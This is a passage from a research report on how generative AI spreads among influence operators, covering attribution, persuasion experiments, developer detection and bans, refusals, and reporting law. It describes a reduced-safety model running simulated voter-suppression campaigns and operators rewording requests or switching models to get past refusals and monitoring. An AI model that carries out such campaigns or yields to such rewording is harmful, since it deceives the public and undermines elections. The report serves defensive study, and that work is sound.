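The researchers ran the test with seven models and seven differently worded requests. As predicted, the three Llama 3 models that Recorded Future had named all changed CopyCop's articles less than the newspaper's. So did Mistral, an open-weight model from a French company, and Zephyr, which is based on it. The gap was largest for Mistral. Google's Gemma changed CopyCop's articles more than the newspaper's, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference.

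The results for Gemma and Qwen make it less likely that CopyCop's articles were simply easier to leave unchanged. Still, the test supports Llama 3 only as one possibility. The differences were small compared with the variation between articles, and the researchers did not test articles known to come from a particular model. If Mistral also left Llama's French largely unchanged, its high score would be weak evidence that CopyCop used Mistral. The operators may have used both families, or a model outside the seven.

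### A shared source or a shared tool

Some of these traces are much stronger evidence than others of a connection between two operators. The table lists other possible explanations for a match.

| Trace found in two operations | Example | Explanation without a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| The same presenter | Wolf News | Both subscribed to the same avatar service |
| Text that resembles one model family | CopyCop | Both downloaded the same free model |
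| Flowery openings and emojis | Falsos Amigos | Many chatbots write like this |
| The same rules in the same order | CopyCop | One copied a published leak |
| The same rules with the same odd mistake | CopyCop | One copied a published leak, mistake included |

Investigators might find a network of fake French news sites with no known tie to Russia. If the rewriting test points to Llama 3, as it did for CopyCop, the odds of a shared source barely change, because Llama is free and popular. But if one of the articles includes an instruction to condemn "Macron/Mercredi", somebody probably passed the file on, or both networks have the same contractor, because two strangers are very unlikely to have come up with that phrase separately.

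The article's date is crucial because Icard and colleagues published the checklist and released the collection, so anyone could have copied the phrase after August 2026. An article from the previous winter would be much better evidence. Investigators would also want to see the phrase more than once, because the checklist is the model's account of its instructions, and *mercredi* may have been the model's mistake rather than the operator's. The French team studied only one operation and made no such comparison.

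Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a common operator than a shared file. After OpenAI exposed the Chinese commenting operation Sneer Review in June 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw X accounts use the same method in campaigns for and against China, and in favour of Russia, Iran's opposition and India's ruling party. Some of the comments reappeared every week. The researchers suspect a commercial operator with several clients. That is the most likely explanation for accounts that contradict one another, but others could also have copied the method from OpenAI's public description.

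### Speed and scale without much of an audience

In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded from nine case studies and public measures of engagement that AI had raised the speed and scale of influence operations but not their quality or reach. Operation Overload used AI to make a fake documentary about the Olympics in Tom Cruise's name. YouTube channels that promoted India put crude imitations of Oprah Winfrey and Barack Obama over still pictures.

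Engagement is difficult to judge from outside. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that used AI voiceovers to make pro-China arguments, collected 120 million views. One study counts it as a failure because real viewers left so few comments. That could mean that bots produced the views, or that many people watched and had nothing to say.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy seem to disagree with Recorded Future about CopyCop. They mention minimal engagement with its posts, whereas Recorded Future writes that its targeted stories regularly attract a lot of real engagement. Both can be right, since people read the stories that influencers promote but mostly not the machine-written articles that fill the sites. AI supplies many more of those articles than of the promoted stories.

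*The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), which maps the pro-Russia influence ecosystem for Google's threat intelligence group, supports the finding on scale. It reports that operators increasingly use generative AI for planning and research as well as content. Sadowski and Wahlstrom also expect Russia to shift more of its effort from Ukraine back to its older targets, including NATO and the European Union.

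Sadowski and Wahlstrom give no audience figures, so their work can't show whether reach has improved. Their work is more useful for understanding how methods spread. Some Russian agencies get tools from contractors, such as NTC Vulkan, which supplied a military intelligence unit. But Sadowski and Wahlstrom also find that separate groups often behave alike because they are reacting to the same events, and that real coordination is less common.

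The finding on quality has held up less well. The Evin Prison video fooled newsrooms in June 2025, and by October 2026 the fake journalists of Bogus Bylines had placed almost 100 articles in existing outlets. Many operators still publish obviously poor material, but they now do so partly by choice.

Some operations have reached more people, mainly where operators could use someone else's existing audience. Dark Clark got its fabrications into the news through local researchers and official denials, and PRISONBREAK did so through editors and a minister. In September 2026, DFRLab reported that a forged *Politico* story, which blamed Europe for Russia's ban on Armenian tomatoes, had appeared in eighteen languages within 29 hours. That figure does not measure readership. Language models make it easier to spread a story that quickly, although enough cooperating outlets could do it with human translators.

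## Experiments on what an operator needs and gains

Case reports describe operators who used AI and were caught, so they can't show how many other people could have done the same or how a campaign would have gone without AI. Experiments can help answer both questions because researchers choose the tools and can compare results with and without them. New operators don't need a teacher or a vendor if a technique takes little money or skill, and more of them will adopt it if the benefit is large.

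An older operation at Russia's Internet Research Agency gives a sense of the labour that AI might replace. It had a team of 400 people and, at its peak around the 2016 US election, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams et al., 2025).

### Personas on a home computer

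In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether models small enough for high-end consumer hardware could do that kind of writing. The four models were Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome, and three open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral. All four ran locally, so their developers could not see how they were used.

Olejnik wrote eight personas as short lists of traits, such as far right, aggressive and sarcastic. Each persona replied to 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. In half the trials the model answered the original post, and in the other half it argued with the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The experiment produced 11,520 replies.

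Another locally run model scored the replies. The main measure, persona fidelity, is the average of a reply's scores for style, tone and political stance, each from 1 to 5. The four models averaged between 4.1 and 4.4, and the scoring model classed no replies as refusals. Arguing made the personas more extreme. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to original posts were both forceful and recognisably partisan, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to counterarguments.

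No human checked whether the personas seemed real. In one of the paper's examples, somebody asks whether the chicken or the egg came first, and the far-right persona sneers at the answer and complains about liberals. The marking model gave this reply full marks for far-right politics, but a forum moderator might have thought it came from a bot. High fidelity scores may therefore partly reflect caricature. The models also often missed the length they were told to write, about 300 characters. In the best case, 59% of replies came within 20% of that length, and in the worst, 3% did. All the replies were short and in English, and Olejnik did not measure whether they persuaded anyone.

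The paper concludes that fully automated influence operations are already feasible on ordinary computers, but its experiment covers only writing replies and marking them. Olejnik says an automated operation also needs a memory for each persona, rules for deciding when to act, and a way to post on real platforms without being traced. The commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had much of this, so a capable programmer can evidently put the parts together, though the operator still has to obtain accounts.

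Changing the model made little difference to the scores. This is consistent with the A2Z operator, who lost access to OpenAI's models and was later found using Anthropic's. The result also suggests that a well-written persona file is more useful to share than advice about which model to use.

### A campaign against 10,000 simulated people

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole influence campaigns on an artificial social network. Language models played ordinary users, the operators' accounts, and a manager who read progress summaries and sent the operators private instructions. Each campaign went through ten phases, including reconnaissance, writing, laundering and amplification.

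The researchers ran each campaign 13 times with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operator accounts, and compared every run with a matching one that had no operators. Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian saw a post, a language model judged its relevance, persuasiveness and direction, and the software updated the score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence in the judgement

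Suppose a post attacks the courts. It has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the civilian's trust in its source is 0.6, the update rate is 0.1, the confidence is 0.8, and both weights are 1. The direction is −1 because the post lowers trust. The civilian's score falls by 0.024. If the same civilian sees the post again, the repetition weight is smaller, so the score falls by less.

Compared with the runs without operators, the campaigns raised average trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. All three results were statistically significant, but the formula made them almost inevitable. It moves civilians' views in the direction of the relevant posts they see, so adding 1,000 accounts that all push one way should shift the average. The size of the shift depends on an update rate that the researchers chose. Olejnik and colleagues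 state that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

The conditions also favored the operators. There was one operator account for every ten civilians, and about half the civilians had a recorded interaction with an operator account. Few known operations have come close to that. Nobody was trying to remove the fake accounts, because the researchers left platform moderation for future work.

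The simulation is better evidence about organisation. Language models carried out a long campaign with a division of labour, and in one test the system handled 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. The simulation ran on data-centre chips, but real operators would need far less computing power because they would not have to simulate the audience.

### Anthropic's test of campaigns run by a model

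Anthropic ran tests in a harder setting, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of part of the system card (the developer's published account of its testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had tools for using simulated social media platforms, where it faced moderation and opposition from other users. In one scenario it had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it had to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training so that refusals would not obscure what the model could do.

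Each scenario had 70 success criteria. Mythos Preview met an average of 59.5% of them in the voting scenario and 42.1% in the other. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, met 54.4% and 33.7%, respectively. A campaign could meet most of the criteria and still fail because it lost all its accounts, so these figures are not chances of success.

Anthropic concluded that people would still have to direct most of the operational steps, and outside evaluators agreed. On its own, the model could not effectively manage personas and networks, coordinate content delivery or deceive people at scale. Anthropic's test required the model to run the whole campaign, whereas the 2025 service could rely on an older Claude model because the operator's own software did the rest. An operator who can program therefore needs much less from a model than the test required.

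The version with full safety training refused both tasks from the start. This suggests that safety training can stop people who openly ask for a voter suppression campaign, but real operators often make requests that sound more innocent, such as the status report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

These scores are also out of date, because Anthropic has since released stronger models. The Mythos Preview results are best treated as a minimum for what the strongest current models could do without their safeguards. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, again has a section on malicious influence campaigns, according to the contents of Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

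### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on output comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which studied a real operation. DC Weekly was a Russian-run site that posed as an American news outlet and used much the same methods as the later CopyCop sites. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and changed little except the outlet's name. On 20 September the wording became original, and one article published that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. From then on, the operators mostly had a model rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media.

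The researchers had downloaded nearly everything on the site before its exposure, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. The researchers chose that period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have made the increase look even larger. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as staffing, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

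They also used AI to help choose stories. Leaked text shows that a model scored articles for importance and gave a 75 to a Fox News piece about alleged abuses by the US tax authority.

Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics after the switch. Their software estimated the share of each article, *p*, that dealt with each of 28 topics, and they calculated the article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one divided equally between two topics scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this measures the mix of topics within each article, not the range across the site. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would average 0, which is lower than the average for a site that published the same two-topic article every day.

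The change in sources is more convincing evidence of a wider range. Copying had limited the operators to outlets that already shared their slant, but the model could translate Russian articles and give mainstream American stories that slant. The site also devoted more of its coverage to crime and guns, even after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it, and analysed 880 responses. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. With only 20 articles, the study could have missed a small loss of persuasiveness.

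AI let DC Weekly's operators publish more articles and hide their origins better. Before the switch to AI, anyone could search for a sentence and find the article it was copied from, but afterwards the same search found nothing. The AI versions showed no sign of being more persuasive than the older articles, but matching them was a good result because those were copied from established propaganda and partisan outlets.

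### Chatbots against champion debaters

A live conversation gives a model more opportunity to persuade than an article does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people in 18,978 online conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how much participants' agreement changed, relative to the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

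| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win cash prizes. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

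In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which helps an operator who doesn't care whether the claims are true.

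A fake farmer who wrote 294 words in under a second would not be believable, so an operator would have to use something like the slower version. Even then, the operator could have a coached champion's persuasive ability in every private chat for very little money. The operator may not need the most capable models either. According to Olejnik, Hackenburg and others found earlier that a small Llama model with extra training matched or beat GPT-4o in several settings.

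Most of the persuasive effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

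Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The 21 points can't be compared directly with the 13 in the debating experiments, which used a different scale.

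Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. This is consistent with the debating result, since a model can be very persuasive in a conversation that most people would never choose to have.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Suppose 10,000 people see the fake farmers' posts, and 2% of them then have a long private chat with one of the farmers. If each chat shifts opinion by 13 points, the average shift across all 10,000 people is 0.26 points. If only 1.9 of the 13 points remain some months later, the average shift is about 0.04 points. The operator might gain more by doubling the number of conversations than by finding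 a model that argues slightly better.

### Why a feed is different

Neither experiment tested a fake account in a real social media feed. The people who talked to the debaters and the AI had agreed to take part, were paid and typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation. A fake account on X has a second or two to catch the attention of someone looking for something else, and X may suspend it first. In the covert experiment, people were using a chatbot for their own purposes. To copy that experiment, an operator would need control of a chatbot that people already used, rather than forty accounts on X.

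Both experiments also left out much of what a persona network does. Forty invented farmers can make support for a dam look common without winning an argument. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe a claim after seeing it repeatedly. A language model can repeat a claim in different words through many accounts. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. An operator who invents farmers is manipulating people, even if everything the farmers write about the dam is true.

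Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in these studies, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who applies the laboratory figures directly to elections. But with so few measurements of opinion, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

An anonymous 2025 field experiment on ChangeMyView, which Olejnik cites, is the closest thing to a test in a real feed. It indicated that AI-written comments could persuade people better than human ones, especially when the AI tailored them to the reader. ChangeMyView is an unusually favourable setting for persuasion, because everyone who posts an opinion there has asked to hear opposing views.

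## What the spread means for monitoring the misuse of frontier models

Even influence operators who don't need a teacher or a vendor need an AI model. Many use frontier models, which are among the most capable available and usually run on their developers' servers. Developers can therefore monitor how customers use these models and cut off those who break the rules. But it is hard to tell operators apart from the millions of people who use the same models to write speeches, advertisements and novels.

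### How a developer finds an operation

Someone at the dam firm might ask a chatbot for forty farmers' biographies, then for forty replies to a teacher's post, each in a different farmer's voice. A novelist could have reasons to ask for either. Other requests are harder to explain innocently. For example, OpenAI found that users in the Burke Institute case had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

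Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes using both classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of misuse, and human investigators. Classifiers alone would produce too many false alarms. In a hypothetical example, operators run 1,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts. The developer's classifier flags 90% of the operators' accounts and mistakenly flags one in a thousand of the others. It therefore flags 900 operators' accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to operators.

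Links between accounts narrow the search. Suppose half of the flagged operators' accounts share a device or payment card with another flagged account, and only 1% of the innocent accounts do. Investigators who look only at linked accounts are left with 450 that belong to operators and 100 that don't. They are now right 82% of the time, but they miss half of the flagged operators.

OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour across many exchanges because translating a text or building a website can be innocent or abusive, depending on the context. Evidence from outside these exchanges can supply that context. In one hacking case, somebody registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

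After banning an operator, a developer can keep a behavioural signature, a description of how the operator worked. The Bangladeshi operator's program, for example, kept sending Claude the same request. If a new account with a new email address sends that request, investigators have a good reason to look at it. Anthropic built detections of this kind because it expected the operator to return. Anthropic has not published how often these detections catch anyone, and an operator who changes routine may evade them.

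Some of the remaining cases were found through outside tips. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, the company found two through tips and seven through its own detection or investigations. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) credits a lead from Meta, and OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) credits published research from Clemson University.

### Two tips and what they added

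In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic that a banned user had returned to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordinated activity in Kenya and found the operator. Anthropic does not say explicitly that both companies had dealt with the same person, but that is the most likely reading.

Neither company has published the tip, but even a distinctive hashtag might have been enough, since the operator's tweets used several. On its own, a request for 50 tweets about electricity prices looks like routine work for a marketing agency. OpenAI's experience gave Anthropic a reason to look more closely at an operation that had reached almost nobody and might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

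All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that tracks the mercenary group, provided the tip about Radio Lengo Songo. Its researchers could identify people in the network and obtain documents from outside Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could see the staff contracts and scoring sheets that its user had drafted with Claude. Together they could connect an account to an organisation, which would have been much harder for either alone.

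The agreement between the two investigations is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not start separately. Investigators who begin with a tip about Wagner are more likely to notice evidence that points to Wagner. The project independently confirmed people's identities, which reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

### What becomes harder to recognise

Anthropic wrote that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind a hacking operation. It made this remark only about hacking, but its influence-operation cases support a similar conclusion. One person in Bangladesh ran an automated news factory, and a single user managed the Emirati operation's fake influencers. Investigators can no longer infer from fluent posts in several languages that a large staff wrote them or that a government paid for them.

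A behavioural signature also becomes less useful as the method it describes spreads. A request for 50 spontaneous-looking tweets with a link in every fifth points to a particular operator if only one makes it, but not if 500 agencies have bought the same template. The Kenyan operator used one template for both retail brands and politicians, so a detector that looked only for political words would have missed the commercial work, and one that looked only for the template might flag advertisers with no political clients.

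Using several companies' models hides more of the operation from each developer. Suppose the dam firm writes the farmers' posts with one company's model, makes their portraits with another's, and edits its progress reports with a third. The first developer sees the propaganda but not who sponsored it, while the third sees the energy ministry's name but none of the posts. This already happens in simpler forms, as in the Stop News and No Bell cases.

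Bans often fail to last. OpenAI reported Stop News in October 2024 and banned accounts linked to it again a year later. A2Z's operator later used Anthropic's models. Others can move to open-weight models, as CopyCop apparently did. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) notes that the rules for Meta's Llama forbid creating or promoting disinformation. Meta cannot monitor compliance when others run the model on their own computers.

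Some operators have nevertheless stayed with hosted models. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from China, although they could have run capable Chinese models locally. OpenAI could not determine why. A banned operator loses roughly the advantage the hosted model has over the best free alternative, so bans will matter less as free models improve.

Operators also rarely need the strongest model a company sells. The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic would have missed all of them if it had monitored only its most advanced models.

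### What refusals achieve

Models withheld some of the help that operators wanted in the cases published in 2026. The operators mostly carried on.

| Case | What the model withheld | What the operators did anyway |
|---|---|---|
| China, "cyber special operations" (OpenAI) | A plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi | Ran the campaign without ChatGPT, then had it polish a status report |
| China, Data Center Bandwagon (OpenAI) | Personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying | Used ChatGPT for other comments, login code and work reports |
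| China, Tech and Tariffs (OpenAI) | Ways to collect data on "key persons" online | Got about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data |
| Russia, Radio Lengo Songo (Anthropic) | Text naming real people as militants, to provoke action by security forces | Switched to claims from anonymous sources |
| Malaysia, BBS (Anthropic) | Help with a dossier that Claude identified as political defamation | Negotiated milder wording and kept building |

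The refusal in Bangui may have protected somebody, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the version with anonymous sources still named the supposed militants. The refusal to plan the Takaichi campaign had less visible effect. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days, which probably hurt it more than the refusal did.

Operators also reworded their requests. In one Russian state-media case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A model can refuse such an instruction, but an editor can still delete the caveats outside the chatbot in a few seconds.

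Much of the other work consisted of ordinary office tasks. The Data Center Bandwagon operators, for example, had ChatGPT extract usernames from text and remove hyperlinks. No sensible rule would forbid those tasks in general. The status reports on harassing dissidents, however, described abuse in the text itself, so a model could reasonably decline to polish them. But it would need to distinguish the police officer from a journalist translating a leaked report or a researcher summarising one.

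Stricter refusals would also have kept OpenAI from learning what it did from the Takaichi report. If operators expect a refusal, they may remove the revealing details from their requests or take the work to an open-weight model. But while a developer keeps helping in order to learn more, it is also improving the operator's documents. The better course is probably to refuse plainly harmful requests, examine the accounts behind them, and ban those whose history supports it.

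Anthropic's tests give some idea of how reliable refusals are. On 600 single requests about elections, half harmful and half legitimate, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step methods of influence operators, the figures fell to 94% and 90%.

A failure rate of 6% matters more if the operator can try again. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure would be 46% at that rate and 65% at a rate of 10%. Real attempts resemble one another, so these figures are only illustrative. Each attempt also gives investigators another chance to notice the account, which is an advantage of combining refusals with monitoring.

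### Five proposals and their costs

A common reporting format would make cases easier to compare. OpenAI arranges its February cases mainly by actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact, while Anthropic describes each operation's life cycle and how the company disrupted it. Neither routinely gives the information most useful for studying spread, such as where the operator got the method and what evidence supports that explanation. A common format could require this information, along with the total number of operations banned. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found rather than typical misuse, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

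Shared databases of incidents already exist, but their usefulness depends on the quality of their entries. OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026) records the Burke Institute case in a short, AI-generated summary. The entry helps people find the case but adds no independent evidence. More detailed entries would take investigators more time, and some fields would have to remain confidential because they might reveal detection methods.

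Developers can also share indicators, the technical traces that let another company recognise the same operation. For LKM, Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites and an identifier that tied the network to one hosting account. Web hosts and other developers can search their records for these. But indicators go out of date quickly, and sharing them can spread mistakes, so a translator whom one company wrongly bans could lose access to every major model.

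A system for sharing tips would also attract false ones. The Chinese police user told ChatGPT that operators had filed thousands of reports against the dissident Hui Bo to get his X account restricted. The user also described AI-generated screenshots used as false evidence and an attempt to fool a platform with forged US court documents. OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were sent, but X had restricted Hui's account. Developers should therefore investigate tips but ban an account only on evidence they have checked themselves.

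Requiring customers to prove who they are would make it harder for one person to open 29 accounts, but LKM and BBS were real companies and might have passed such a check. Criminals can also get around checks by using somebody else's access. Anthropic describes hackers who used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and fraudulent resellers of Claude who collected their customers' login details.

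Some customers reach a model through another company's cloud service, so the developer may not deal with them directly. In 2024 Anthropic was working with Amazon and Google to detect election-related misuse of its models through their cloud services. Checking only resellers and customers who generate text in bulk would cost less than checking everyone, and would still let a dissident ask a few questions anonymously.

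Outside researchers could study questions that developers have little time for. For example, they could look for shared rules and copied mistakes in the doctrine files from the Emirati and Iranian operations. But such files can include personal information about victims, such as the Iranian exiles' records linking named people to arrests, and publishing them would let anyone copy them. Developers could instead let approved researchers compare the files on the developers' own computers without taking copies.

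Tracking techniques instead of actors would measure spread more directly. A developer could count how many apparently unconnected customers each month asked its model to write replies from large sets of invented people. OpenAI already sorts hackers' requests into categories from a shared framework, including one for help with evading detection, but its February influence cases have no equivalent table. The count would cover only the operators a company notices, and some of the customers counted would be novelists or honest advertisers. Technique counts are most useful as an addition to ordinary investigations, because investigators must identify the actor before a government can impose sanctions or voters can learn who is trying to influence them.

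Of these proposals, adopting a short common form and sharing checked leads would be the easiest to start with, because neither requires every user to hand over a passport or every company to open its records.

### Privacy, free expression and political work

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal problems, and many would object to a stranger reading those conversations in search of propaganda. Even in the favourable example above, investigators would examine 100 innocent accounts. Developers can reduce the intrusion by limiting human review to accounts with several warning signs, deleting irrelevant material and having an outsider audit the searches. But even a system that works well cannot find covert operators without intruding on some innocent people's privacy.

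Monitoring can also threaten free expression. An Iranian activist writing under a false name may look much like a member of the exile operation, and a government could press a developer to report the government's critics. Rules should therefore target deception rather than opinion. They would allow a person to use a pseudonym but not to pose as forty farmers. This distinction won't settle every case, particularly when real influencers conceal who pays them, but it gives reviewers something to check besides the politics of a post.

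American companies also face accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives, which makes any enforcement around elections contentious. Bernard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mark a model down in their bias tests if it refuses to discuss some political topics. That gives the companies a reason to avoid crude bans on political content.

Legitimate campaigns could lose useful help too. A small party might use a model to translate an honest leaflet into five languages, which a richer party could pay people to do. According to Bernard, OpenAI's statement on the midterms forbids campaign messages for or against a candidate at scale but seems to allow other campaign uses, while its formal policy bans political campaigning altogether. This discrepancy could make it hard for campaign staff to know which rule to follow.

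Anthropic permits some campaign content, and half of its 600 test requests were legitimate and Claude was supposed to answer them. A registered campaign could also verify its identity and label its material, which covert operators are unwilling to do. Developers would still need to offer quick appeals, because restoring an account after election day does little to help a candidate.

### What developers have to report

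California's SB 53 does not require developers to report ordinary influence operations. According to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, some thefts of model weights, loss of control that injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

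Under this law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight. If the fake farmers' posts provoked a riot that killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough, but the firm's employees were directing the posts, and writing them is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. The developer would probably have nothing to report under the law.

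The public might not learn much if influence operations were added to the list. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, must be anonymised and aggregated. Researchers trying to trace a technique from one operator to another would need more detail.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It too is aimed at catastrophic harm, so it would almost certainly not cover the operations described in the developers' reports.

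The EU comes closer to covering them. Developers of general-purpose models can follow its voluntary code of practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers covered by the code's safety chapter must always assess the potential for harmful manipulation, along with three other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they may also need to consider wider risks, including harms to democratic processes.

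The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, provides for reports on serious incidents as well as assessments of what a model could do. The AI Act defines serious incidents as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An operation that stopped people from voting or exposed dissidents' private data might qualify under the last of these, but batches of tweets that nobody read almost certainly would not.

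Developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic first ran its tests of autonomous influence campaigns in 2026, before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

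Such tests could identify a model that could replace an operation's staff, but a model below any threshold for dangerous persuasion could still write the Kenyan operator's tweets and polish the Chinese police user's reports.

Whether these cases become public therefore depends largely on what each company chooses to look for and disclose. Bernard found no mention of campaigns using Google's generative AI in the company's recent bulletin on influence operations, although OpenAI had reported in February that the No Bell operator appeared to be using Google's Gemini. Google may have dealt with that operator privately. Bernard also found that xAI, which makes the Grok models, had no clear policies on elections.

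## What the spread means for international norms

A developer can ban a government's operators, but the operators can switch to an open-weight model or hire a contractor. Other governments can put more pressure on the sponsoring government, for example by accusing it of breaking international law. That accusation is hard to support because most of the relevant rules developed around armies, embassies and spies, and governments have never agreed on how those rules apply to fake online personas.

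### The existing rules

Lawyers usually start with the principle of non-intervention, partly because it is well established, as Wheatley notes in *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy*. The International Court of Justice set out two conditions for a breach in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contra rebels. The interference has to concern something a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it has to be coercive. Governments may criticise one another, lobby and broadcast to each other's citizens. According to the Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace*, interference is not illegal in itself and becomes unlawful intervention only if it is coercive.

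States can also argue that an influence operation violates their sovereignty, meaning their authority over their own territory and public functions. France holds that an online operation can violate sovereignty without coercing anyone. Britain regards sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, so in its view an operation would have to breach one of those rules to be unlawful.

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behaviour online, which the General Assembly later endorsed. They deal mainly with hacking and infrastructure, and none mentions fake personas. The Pall Mall Process (2025), a British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools, restates several of these norms in its code of practice for states. One is that states should not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online.

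Human rights law limits how governments may respond. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people's freedom to seek, receive and share information across borders. Governments may restrict this freedom only by law and only where necessary for listed purposes, such as protecting public order or other people's rights. They may not restrict a statement just because it is false or comes from abroad.

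### A forged recording in La Paz

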